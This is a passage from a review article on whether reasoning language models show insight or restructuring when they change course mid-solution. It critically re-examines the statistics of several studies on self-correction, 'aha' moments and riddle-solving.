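Ormerod and Ross also argue that constraint relaxation is puzzling, because a solver would have to suppress knowledge of arithmetic to find III = III = III and use the same knowledge to check it. The objection seems too strong. To find the answer, a solver has to drop the expectation that an equation has only one equals sign, but can still use the knowledge that 3 equals 3 to check it.

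The timing of a solution doesn't settle whether it came from restructuring or ordinary search. Among Köhler's apes, Sultan seemed to grasp a solution at once, while Koko made uneven progress towards one. A solver's representation of the problem could change piece by piece, and an ordinary search could jump to a new kind of move when the last promising option fails.

### Process or feeling?

Researchers also disagree about what "insight" refers to. Many recent studies classify a solution as insightful if the solver reports an "Aha!" feeling. Ormerod and Ross call this circular, because researchers treat the feeling as proof of a process and then use that process to explain the feeling. People also report "Aha!" feelings for wrong answers and for problems that need no restructuring. However, Bilalić and colleagues found that solvers who turned to the plus sign earlier also felt that the solution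 came less suddenly, so the feeling does provide some information about the process.

In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) separated the aha feeling from restructuring by asking 377 students for the first move they considered on each of four puzzles. A wrong first move shows that the solver started with an unhelpful view of the puzzle. If the feeling marked restructuring, it should have been strongest when people recovered from a wrong start, but it was strongest when the first move was already right. For reasoning models, it is more useful to define insight by the process of restructuring than by the feeling.

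An impasse doesn't have to be a feeling either. PRODIGI reaches one when no available move makes enough progress. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, gives a more general version, in which the return on step t is the progress it brings divided by its cost:

η_t = ΔV_t / c_t

A sustained fall in η is a bottleneck. Looking for a new representation is then worthwhile if finding one and solving the problem with it is expected to take less effort than continuing with the current one. Aenugu illustrates this with episodes from the history of mathematics but has not tested it in an experiment. For a model, effort could be measured by the number of tokens it writes, but progress would be harder to measure.

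### A checklist

The studies suggest looking for four things, in this order. The four don't include a correct answer or an announcement such as "wait" or "aha".

1. The solver starts with a wrong representation. The early moves all come from one view of the problem, and that view can't lead to the solution. In the matchstick problem, the solver's first move and early eye movements stay with the numerals.
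2. The solver stalls. Attempts repeat or vary without getting any closer, or they stop. The invented trace for 48 × 25 in the first section fails here, because the model changes its method straight after its first answer, without having run out of moves.
3. The representation changes. Some evidence other than the answer shows that the solver now treats the parts of the problem differently, for example by giving weight to a sign that had seemed fixed. The change can be gradual.
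4. New moves follow from the change. The solver does something that the earlier view ruled out, such as laying the upright stick of the plus sign flat, and can often do it again on the next problem of the same kind. Some of the students whom Bilalić and colleagues told about the signs looked at them for a while, then went back to the numerals and never solved the problem.

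## Are answers more accurate when a model changes course?

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University examined over a million traces and found that answers were usually less accurate when the model changed course. These shifts in reasoning were also rare. They concluded that the shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a way for models to correct themselves.

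Most of their data come from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics alone. All the runs used DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm.

They saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps and tested each one eight times on every problem at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. The test problems were the 500 in MATH-500, 130 crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour boards.

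To find shifts, a program first searched each trace for a cue such as "wait", "actually" or "contradiction". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting an idea or switching methods. Uncertain cases counted as no shift. By this standard, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift.

The cue search could miss changes of course that contain no cue. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro checked 100 mathematics responses without cues and found no shifts. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is higher than the 2.6% the detector found in the small model's mathematics traces. People also find shifts hard to judge. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

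### The formal aha moment

The paper's formal aha moment is a stricter event than a shift and applies to one problem at one checkpoint, k. It requires earlier failure, few earlier shifts and a gain in accuracy when the model shifts:

P_i(correct) < δ₁ for every earlier checkpoint i

P_i(shift) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i

P_k(correct | shift) − P_k(correct) > δ₃

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ set how strict each condition is. With eight traces per problem, a threshold of 1/8 corresponds to one trace.

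For the small Qwen model at temperature 0.7, between 0.45% and 2.80% of the combinations of problem and checkpoint met the definition of an aha moment, depending on the first two thresholds. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro call these events vanishingly rare. But the strictest setting allows no earlier correct answers, so each problem can have at most one aha moment in 20 checkpoints. At that setting, a rate of 0.45% means about 9% of the problems had one.

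### Most shifts came from puzzles the model could not solve

Across all 723,200 traces from the small Qwen model, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in those without. These averages combine three very different tasks and can be recalculated from the results for each task.

| | Mathematics | Crosswords | Rush Hour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 320,000 | 83,200 | 320,000 | 723,200 |
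| Share with a shift | 2.65% | 1.22% | 14.32% | 7.65% |
| Traces with a shift | 8,467 | 1,015 | 45,818 | 55,300 |
| Correct, with a shift | 1,215 | 204 | 1 or 2 | about 1,420 |
| Accuracy with a shift | 14.35% | 20.10% | 0.00% | 2.57% |
| Traces without a shift | 311,533 | 82,185 | 274,182 | 667,900 |
| Correct, without a shift | about 101,870 | about 7,860 | about 70 | about 109,800 |
| Accuracy without a shift | 32.70% | 9.56% | 0.03% | 16.44% |

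Rush Hour accounts for 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without. The model solved almost no Rush Hour boards, whether it changed course or not, so these traces lower the average accuracy of traces with a shift much more than that of traces without one.

If shifts had made no difference on any of the three tasks, the 8,467 mathematics traces with a shift would have been right 32.70% of the time, and the 1,015 crossword traces 9.56% of the time. That gives about 2,880 correct answers out of 55,300, or 5.2%, which would still leave a pooled gap of 11.2 percentage points. So about four-fifths of the actual 13.9-point gap reflects which task the traces came from.

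The gap remains large in mathematics alone, where accuracy was 14.35% for traces with a shift and 32.70% for traces without one. This difference of 18.35 points is larger than in the pooled data, but the ratio is smaller. Traces without a shift were 2.3 times as likely to be right, compared with 6.4 times in the pooled data.

The mathematics gap has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a model may change course more often on the problems it finds hardest. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore fitted a regression with a separate term for each problem, so that traces were compared with others on the same problem. With problem and temperature held fixed, traces with a shift were still less likely to be correct, but the gap shrank from 37.9 points to 8.3 in the larger Qwen model and from 17.6 to 5.3 in Llama. Much of the apparent harm, though not all of it, therefore comes from differences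 in the problems on which shifts occur.

### The crossword results

Crosswords seem to be the exception, since accuracy was 10.5 points higher in traces with a shift. However, the paper's entropy analysis covers the same number of crossword traces and reports accuracy 6.2 points lower with a shift, and the paper does not explain the difference. The positive figure can be recomputed from the results at each temperature, which run from +28.2 points at temperature 0 to −4.5 at 0.7.

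The two analyses may have used different sets of shift labels. For crosswords at temperature 0.7, shifts appear in 2.43% of traces in one table but 0.10% in another, although both tables nominally use the same GPT-4o detector. For mathematics, the figures are 2.17% and 0.30%.

Even the positive figure is weak evidence that shifts help. The crossword instructions required the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so some of the shifts were scripted. They also included a worked example for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" (INSOLE), with a wrong attempt and its correction. The same clue appears in the test results. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro present one trace for it as an aha moment, but that trace repeats the example's correction almost word for word.

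Each clue produced 640 traces, and only 204 crossword traces with a shift were correct, so copying on this one clue could explain much of the benefit. With the clue held fixed, the benefit fell to 3.3 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Training, temperature and uncertainty

Shifts did not become more useful as training went on. At temperature 0.7, with the problem and training step held fixed, accuracy was 6.2 points lower in mathematics and 3.1 points lower in crosswords when the model shifted. But the small model learned little that could have made its shifts more useful. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 10 to 13 of the 130 clues in crosswords, and stayed near zero in Rush Hour.

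In mathematics, traces with a shift were less accurate at all four temperatures, by 11.8 to 23.6 points before adjusting for the problem. The paper also lists effects of 0.3 to 1.1 points for the three lower temperatures, supposedly with the problem held fixed. Each equals the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift, so these don't seem to be the same kind of estimate as the raw gaps.

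To measure uncertainty, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each trace. If shifts were a symptom of instability, they should be more common in traces with high entropy. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy doubled the odds of a shift in crosswords and raised them by 19% in Rush Hour, but lowered them by 42% in mathematics. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest that when the model is uncertain in mathematics, it wanders without clearly changing its plan. Even if so, the mathematics result counts against their description of shifts as symptoms of unstable inference.

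In mathematics, the most uncertain fifth of traces had accuracy 7.4 points lower when they contained a shift than when they didn't. In the other traces, the gap was 22.9 points. After controlling for the problem, the effect in the uncertain fifth was indistinguishable from zero, so shifts may make little difference to accuracy there. Uncertainty was averaged over the whole trace, including the part after the shift, so it can't show whether the model was uncertain when it changed course.

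### Telling the model to reconsider

The models' own shifts seldom improved accuracy, but prompting a model to reconsider did in mathematics. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro let the small Qwen model answer once, then queried it again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points in crosswords and hardly changed in Rush Hour.

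The larger models gave mixed results on subsets of the mathematics traces. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen improved from 55.1% to 61.1%, but Llama fell from 44.2% to 40.0%.

The paper reports no second pass without the cue. Sampling another answer from the same prompt would not raise average accuracy, so luck doesn't explain the 8.4-point gain. However, the cue also asks the model to think step by step, an instruction researchers have used since 2022 to get models to reason. The three alternative cues in a follow-up test also combined doubt with advice to work carefully. A second pass with only the advice would have shown whether suggesting an error added anything.

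D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also found that the cue helped most when the model was uncertain. In a larger set of mathematics traces, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points in the rest. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean. An uncertain first attempt has often gone unusually badly, so a fresh attempt would tend to do better even without a cue. When they controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty, measured as entropy, no longer predicted success on the second pass in these traces. The follow-up test found a strong relationship with the same controls, but it used only 500 pairs of answers per cue.

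### Do low accuracy and rare aha moments rule out insight?

Psychologists look for a solver who gets stuck and then represents the problem differently. The first condition of the formal definition instead requires earlier checkpoints to have failed, but their failure is no evidence that the current version got stuck within its own trace. The condition would also exclude a model that did get stuck and restructured the problem if an earlier checkpoint had once solved it.

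The third condition, a gain in accuracy, excludes false insights, which are sudden, convincing solutions that turn out to be wrong. People have them too, so a study of insight in models should be able to detect them. The condition also makes it impossible to test whether aha moments improve accuracy, because they do so by definition.

The definition can also include events that are not insights. The paper prints five examples from mathematics, and in each, only one of the eight traces contained a shift and only that trace counted as correct. If one of eight traces has a shift and one is correct, they will be the same trace one time in eight by chance. In one example, the model calculates an angle of −40°, writes that an angle should be positive and answers 40.

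Two of the five examples end in answers that can't be right. One gives −1/8 for the sum of two positive numbers, and the other gives −1/27 for a sum of absolute values. The statistics printed beside them still count both as correct, so either the examples or the scoring contains an error.

The choice of models limits the conclusion further. All three trained models are small and come from families that rarely write "wait" unless trained to. Their instructions for mathematics also capped each response at 750 tokens, which leaves little room to abandon one method and complete another. In some cases, a model may have changed course and then answered wrongly because it ran out of space.

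d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to see whether the pattern held in other models. The main text reports a shift rate of 0.4% to 0.6% for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, based on one trace per problem. That is two or three shifts in 500 traces. A table based on eight traces per problem reports a rate of 4.7% to 5.2%. More traces would make the estimate more precise but should not raise it eightfold at the same temperature, and the paper gives no other reason for the change.

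Even the higher rate is probably too low, because the detector read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, and DeepSeek-R1 often writes far more. In the larger sample, the model was right 17% to 25% of the time with a shift and 53% to 56% without one. Both ranges are suspiciously low, since *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of leading models on the same problems above 95%. The length limit, answer format or strict scoring may have lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores.

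### What models do after their first answer

Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues called the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection.

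Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, which means a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first ones. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

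A low share of corrections doesn't mean the models were bad at correcting errors. If the first answer is right and the model checks it five times, all five reflections are confirmatory because there is nothing to fix. A more informative measure is how many wrong first answers the model goes on to correct.

A second experiment gives a rough estimate of how much reflection helps. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop the reasoning model Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a possible answer. The average error rate was 19.1% with early stopping and 15.3% without it, so continuing removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, the error rate was 5.6% with early stopping and 2.6% without it, so continuing removed more than half of the errors. These figures may overstate the value of reflection, because the detector sometimes stops the model before it has reached a real answer.

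Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces that contain reflections. They took DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B traces that ended correctly and made six training sets of 28 million tokens each, cutting the traces after the first appearance of an answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. For traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflections for only 0.3.

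Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern in two other models. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, while the accuracy gained from reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Training models on more examples of successful correction did not help. Kang and colleagues varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of training traces in which a wrong answer was corrected. The resulting models were about equally accurate. When a model's current answer was wrong, its next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time, regardless of that share.

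Kang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reflections improve first answers by exposing the model to several ways of solving the same problem. Their method also counts everything before the first answer as ordinary forward reasoning, including dead ends and changes of approach. A model that gets stuck, restructures the problem and then gives a correct first answer would therefore appear to have got it right on the first try.

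### Correction, doubt and correct answers

A third study found that traces with self-correction were more accurate. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, analysed 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. Some were reasoning models and others were ordinary instruction-following models, and some could also process images. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours appeared in each trace. For each behaviour b, they then calculated its "lift":

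Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Self-correction here means any revision of an earlier step, including a small arithmetic repair. It appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the test, and in 3% to 15% of responses from the other models. The table shows the lift, in percentage points, for self-correction and three other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Lift, text-only models | Lift, models that process images |
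|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | −16.1 |

Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed uncertainty much more often than ordinary models. But the behaviours with the highest lift, such as well-matched confidence, were about equally common in both kinds of model. Nyandwi and colleagues call this mismatch the Amplification-Lift Gap.

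The gap may partly reflect how GPT-4o labelled the traces. It received the correct answer with each trace, so it could easily label a confident but wrong one as overconfident. Text-only models were right in 99.6% of the traces that it labelled as well matched in confidence and in 20.0% of the others, so the label comes close to recording correctness itself. Self-correction may therefore be a real behaviour that ranks low only because it is compared with a label based partly on success.

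Nyandwi and colleagues also had the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were 26.7 points more accurate than those without. The gap was 7.8 points for the version without reasoning training. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's corresponding comparison, traces that changed course were 8.3 points less accurate. The studies used different models and length limits, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted only material changes of plan that came with a cue. The results may also differ because fixing a small mistake improves accuracy and abandoning a method does not.

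The association was stronger among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure of reasoning. Of these, traces with self-correction were 39 points more accurate than those without it. Part of this gap comes from selecting traces with errors, since a model that makes an error and still answers correctly will usually have corrected it.

The accuracy gain from self-correction was also smaller in larger models. In a family of models that process images, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The largest model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. Larger models may make fewer errors that need correcting, so more of their corrections may concern details that don't affect the answer.

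### Why an accuracy gap cannot settle the cause

Nyandwi and colleagues stress that lift is descriptive. Holding the problem fixed makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove the main difficulty, which is that a model usually changes course because something has already gone wrong. Take an invented set of 100 traces on a single problem:

| How the trace begins | Does the model change course? | Traces | Correct |
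|---|---|---|---|
| Well | No | 60 | 57 |
| With an error | Yes | 20 | 8 |
| With an error | No | 20 | 1 |

Among traces that begin with an error, changing course raises accuracy from 5% to 40%, provided that those that change course and those that don't are otherwise alike. Across all traces, those that change course are right less often, 40% of the time (8 of 20) compared with 72.5% (58 of 80) for the rest. A regression that held the problem fixed would still make changing course look harmful, because it would not account for which traces began with an error.

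The bias can also make corrections look more helpful than they are. A model might revise an earlier line only after it has found the right answer another way. Traces with a correction would then be more accurate even if deleting the correction changed nothing. The same-problem estimates of −8.3 and +26.7 points could therefore both describe the data accurately without either measuring the effect of changing course.

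When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's larger Qwen model was prompted to make a second pass at temperature 0.7, it was right 45.1% of the time if its first trace had contained a shift and 64.7% of the time if it had not. The problems on which it shifted were evidently harder for it on the second pass too, unless the failed first attempt itself made the second less accurate.

Isolating the effect of changing course would require resampling from the same partial trace, as Bogdan and colleagues did. The early-stopping experiment comes closest among these three studies because the researchers decided when the reasoning ended. But stopping removes everything that would have followed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a new approach from that of a repeated check or more computation.

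## Do models restructure a problem after getting stuck?

A rebus puzzle hides a word or phrase in the position, shape or sound of letters and pictures. Solvers often have to give up the obvious reading, as they do with matchstick problems, so rebuses are better for studying restructuring than ordinary mathematics. In a pilot for *AhaPro*, ten models attempted 12 rebuses, 12 competition mathematics problems and 12 problems from MATH-500. The researchers counted 63 substantive changes of view in the traces on rebuses, 38 on competition mathematics and 3 on MATH-500. Studies that rely on MATH-500 may therefore have very little restructuring to detect.

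### Telling a change of view from reflective wording

The main experiment used 400 rebuses, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. Eleven models saw each picture, wrote out their reasoning and gave an answer. Their accuracy ranged from 14.2% to 57.2%. The researchers used language models to help divide each reasoning trace into steps and record three things after each step: the candidate answers, the evidence (the clues used so far and how the model interprets them) and the verification state (whether those clues support the current answer or conflict with it).

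Any sign of reconsideration, such as a "wait", a failed check or a new answer, counts as a candidate event. A candidate event is substantive only if the model already had some view of the puzzle; something identifiable triggered the change; the answer, evidence or verification actually changed; and the model tied the change to clues in the picture.

In one English puzzle, the letters M and A stand inside a large E, and the answer is Maine. Gemini 3.5 Flash first described the picture as "M and A in E" and wrote that this sounded like "man-in-the-moon" or "men in...". It then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and reached Maine by using the word "in" as two letters, M + A + IN + E. This passage is a substantive event. In the next step, the model wrote "Let us reconsider" but gave the same answer for the same reason, so that passage is only a candidate.

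The researchers score the quality of a state as the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

Q = (answer + evidence + verification) / 3

Before the change, the answer was wrong (0), the model had found the clues but used them loosely (0.5), and the clues only partly fitted the answer (0.5), so Q was 0.33. Afterwards all three scores were 1, so Q rose by 0.67. The model kept the new answer, which makes this a "functional" event.

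The Maine trace is a weak case of insight by the psychologists' checklist. The model started with wrong guesses, and treating "in" as letters gave it a new move. But it never got stuck, because it dropped both guesses immediately, and it had described the picture correctly from the start. *AhaPro* does not require an impasse, so its substantive events include quick repairs like this one.

### What followed when models reconsidered

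Added up across the eleven models, the traces contained 19,165 candidate events and 6,386 substantive ones. The substantive events ended in five ways.

| Outcome | What the model did | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Found a better state and kept it | 2,413 | 38% |
| Missed | Found a better state but did not keep it | 1,435 | 22% |
| Ineffective | Adopted a state that was no better | 1,119 | 18% |
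| Unresolved | Explored without finding or adopting anything better | 1,073 | 17% |
| Regressive | Adopted a worse state | 346 | 5% |

There was roughly one functional event for every eight candidates. Models that write a lot, such as ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro, dominate these totals. The share of better states that a model found but did not adopt ranged from 7.7% for GPT-5.5 (3 of 39) to 60.2% for Doubao (653 of 1,084).

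The closest thing to an impasse in the data is a trace in which the model identifies a conflict between a clue and its answer. The share of these traces with no effective revision afterwards ranged from 32.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max to 66.9% for MiniMax M3. Models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 made no effective revision in 54% of these traces but kept its old answer in only 14%, so when it failed, it had usually dropped the answer without finding a better one. Qwen 3.8 Max kept its old answer in most of its failures.

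All eleven models still ended more accurate than they began, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points, but the gain was statistically clear in only four. Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain depends on a single switch between two close variants of a Chinese idiom. In the traces where the researchers could identify both a first and a final answer, the models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers (7%) and changed 33 of 744 right ones to wrong ones (4%). Of the 115 corrections, 103 came with a functional event that made the answer correct, but this is close to true by definition, since moving from a wrong answer to a right one raises the score.

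The full coding identifies effective revisions more accurately than a search for reflective phrases. Human reviewers confirmed 62 effective revisions in 110 traces. The phrase search found 48 of them but also flagged 37 passages that were not effective revisions, while the full coding found 49 with only 11 false alarms. The coding is less reliable at locating events within a trace. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max, which are also among the models under test, both coded the same 50 traces. They agreed about 90% of the time on whether a trace contained a substantive event, but their match on individual events was 77% on a standard measure of overlap.

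A larger problem is that the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3. These models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it, so their results may not carry over to the traces they write when reasoning is on. Kimi K3 wrote an average of more than 19,000 characters per puzzle, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 105, about one sentence, which is too short to show an impasse.

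### Right answers that models write down and reject

Traditional Japanese children's riddles, called nazonazo, depend on similar reinterpretations. A classic one asks which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 201 such riddles to 38 models released between 2023 and 2025. People attempted 120 of the riddles and averaged 52.9%. Reasoning models averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%. Only GPT-5 came within the margin of error of the human average.

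Four models produced usable traces. Mizumoto and colleagues searched these for what they call verification failure, in which the correct answer to a riddle appeared in the trace but the model gave a different final answer. This accounted for 39% of the wrong answers from Grok 4, 31% from DeepSeek-R1, 25% from Claude Opus 4 and 5% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some traces showed the reverse, a false insight in which the model settled confidently on a wrong reinterpretation.

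If these models did consider the right answer and reject it, they found the new move but misjudged its value. Mizumoto and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the search misses correct ideas expressed in different words. But the search can also overcount, because it matches the answer as a string of characters, and a short Japanese word can appear in a trace without the model proposing it as a solution. Language may also explain some of the differences between models. Gemini wrote 94% of its traces in English, where a Japanese answer has fewer chances to appear, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote all of its traces in Japanese. Developers of closed models also often release only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out a rejected candidate.

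### Does removing the first idea help?

People also stick with a first idea. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people measured out water with three jars. After several problems that needed the same long formula, they had to get 20 units from jars holding 23, 49 and 3. Many used the formula again, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, and overlooked 23 − 3. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes this kind of mental set as a solution path that progressively narrows the search, and notes that informed outsiders can take a fresh look at a problem when experts fail to.

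An experimenter can make a model look at a problem afresh by deleting its earlier reasoning. *AhaPro* did this with Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, using traces in which the model had settled on an answer and then noticed a conflict. The model restarted from that point either with its earlier reasoning or with only the picture, the task and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

| | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed |
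|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, repeated | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Wrong answer, replaced by another wrong one | 20 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 18 of 44 | 33 of 44 |
| Wrong answer, corrected | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Right answer, lost | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Without their earlier reasoning, both models repeated their wrong answers far less often, so the earlier text did hold them to their first idea. But they mostly moved to other wrong answers, and the rise in corrections was too small to rule out chance. They also lost more right answers. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected five more answers and lost three more right ones, while Qwen 3.8 Max corrected two more and lost five more.

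The researchers also let each model make three independent attempts per puzzle and then choose among them. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer on 16 of the 60 puzzles when it started fresh, without its earlier reasoning, and on 8 when it kept that reasoning. But it chose the right answer on only 10 of the 16 puzzles, so it corrected no more answers than with a single fresh attempt. Qwen 3.8 Max produced the right answer on 9 puzzles in both conditions and chose it every time. With a single attempt, it corrected 5 answers when it kept its reasoning and 7 when it started fresh.

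The comparison with Luchins is loose because his participants carried a habit over from earlier problems, whereas the models were following their own text on the same problem. Deleting the text also shortened the input and replaced the model's own account of the conflict with a standard one, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered. An answer counted as repeated only if it matched exactly, so some "new" answers may be close variants of old ones.

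Results on hard mathematics are similar. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 484 failed traces from four models. A language model given the correct answers attributed 89% of the failures to an early wrong commitment, such as a false assumption, that later reflection did not undo. The sample excluded traces in which a model recovered and answered correctly, so the study doesn't show how often models recover from wrong commitments.

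Chen and colleagues' restart experiment is more informative. They cut traces at different points and had the model continue from there. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when restarted just before the wrong commitment, 6.7% from a later passage where it had begun to question its work, and 4.3% from random points. Two smaller models showed the same order. Questioning an assumption was thus less effective than never having written it down, though passages of doubt were still better starting points than random ones. Even without the wrong commitment, GPT-OSS-20B failed most of the time.

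A model can make a false assumption early without settling on an answer early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked which option a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, favoured as it reasoned about multiple-choice questions on images. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. In the rest, its preference could still change after that point.

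### Recovering from someone else's wrong start

Another way to test recovery is to give the model a wrong start. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by inserting text at the beginning of a model's trace and letting the model continue. The text was empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. They mainly tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

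The large models almost always recognized an irrelevant text when asked only whether it addressed the problem. When their own reasoning traces began with the same kind of text, they often failed to recover from it. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% from its original level. Larger models did not recover better from short irrelevant openings, after which the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

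Yang, Lee and colleagues then read 30 of the largest model's successes and 30 of its failures after such openings. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed that it was working on a different question, as in "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry." In 28 of the failures, it continued with the irrelevant topic. Yet 29 of the 30 failures contained at least one self-correction moment. The model had reconsidered details of its work without noticing that it was solving the wrong problem.

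Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the text was a complete wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. As with Tsui's planted errors, part of the gain may come from making the model continue after a final answer. For the other kinds of text, the gain was 2 to 13 points, and an instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

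These experiments give the model a wrong first view of the problem, but they don't get it stuck. A model that continues an unrelated text about photosynthesis can still take many further steps within that topic. Its failure is more like losing track of the question than running out of ideas.

### When the trick is the first thing a model thinks of

For many classic riddles, a model may not start with the wrong view of the problem. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday because three days have passed.

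Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. People started with the literal reading and had trouble getting past it. The models often started with the trick and applied it even when the problem had none, though Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this.

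Memory explains part of the difference. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue, and models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely to solve its altered version. So a correct answer to a famous riddle isn't evidence of restructuring. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the study shows which interpretation comes first, but not whether a long reasoning trace would have corrected it.

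The rebuses in *AhaPro* and the Japanese riddles also came largely from public sources. The models' low scores suggest that they had not memorised most of the answers, but they may have remembered the ones they got right. Corrections within a trace are therefore better evidence than overall accuracy.

Extended reasoning did not help in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which asked an open model whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The correct answer is to drive, because walking leaves the car behind. With reasoning on, the model still chose wrongly in 85% to 100% of its attempts, depending on the prompt. In one trace it considered speed, weather and effort, and mentioned where the car might be once without pursuing it. Reasoning appeared to help in the first version of the experiment only because a length limit cut off many traces before they reached an answer.

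Models also seem to hold on to the literal reading of pictures. *CREATE* (2026) took a standard creativity test, in which the solver looks for one word that connects several cue words, and replaced the cue words with photographs. Models named what a photograph showed in 22.8% of their wrong answers, compared with 8.9% for people. The best model solved 90% of the puzzles when given the cue words as text, so much of the difficulty lay in getting from a picture to the right word. A preliminary test for *CreativityBench* (2026), using 100 tasks that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, found that step-by-step prompting made solutions more practical but not more creative.

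Seeing the picture correctly is also a large part of solving a rebus. In another *AhaPro* experiment, three models attempted 100 puzzles with and without a written description of the image, such as a note that a star has curved lines trailing behind it. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding a hint about how to interpret the clues raised it by another 5 points for one model and 1 point for another, and lowered it by 2 points for the third. If wrong interpretation had been the main obstacle, the hint should have helped more. However, the hint was general, and some students in the matchstick experiments also failed after a hint.

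### Stalls and new readings that leave no words

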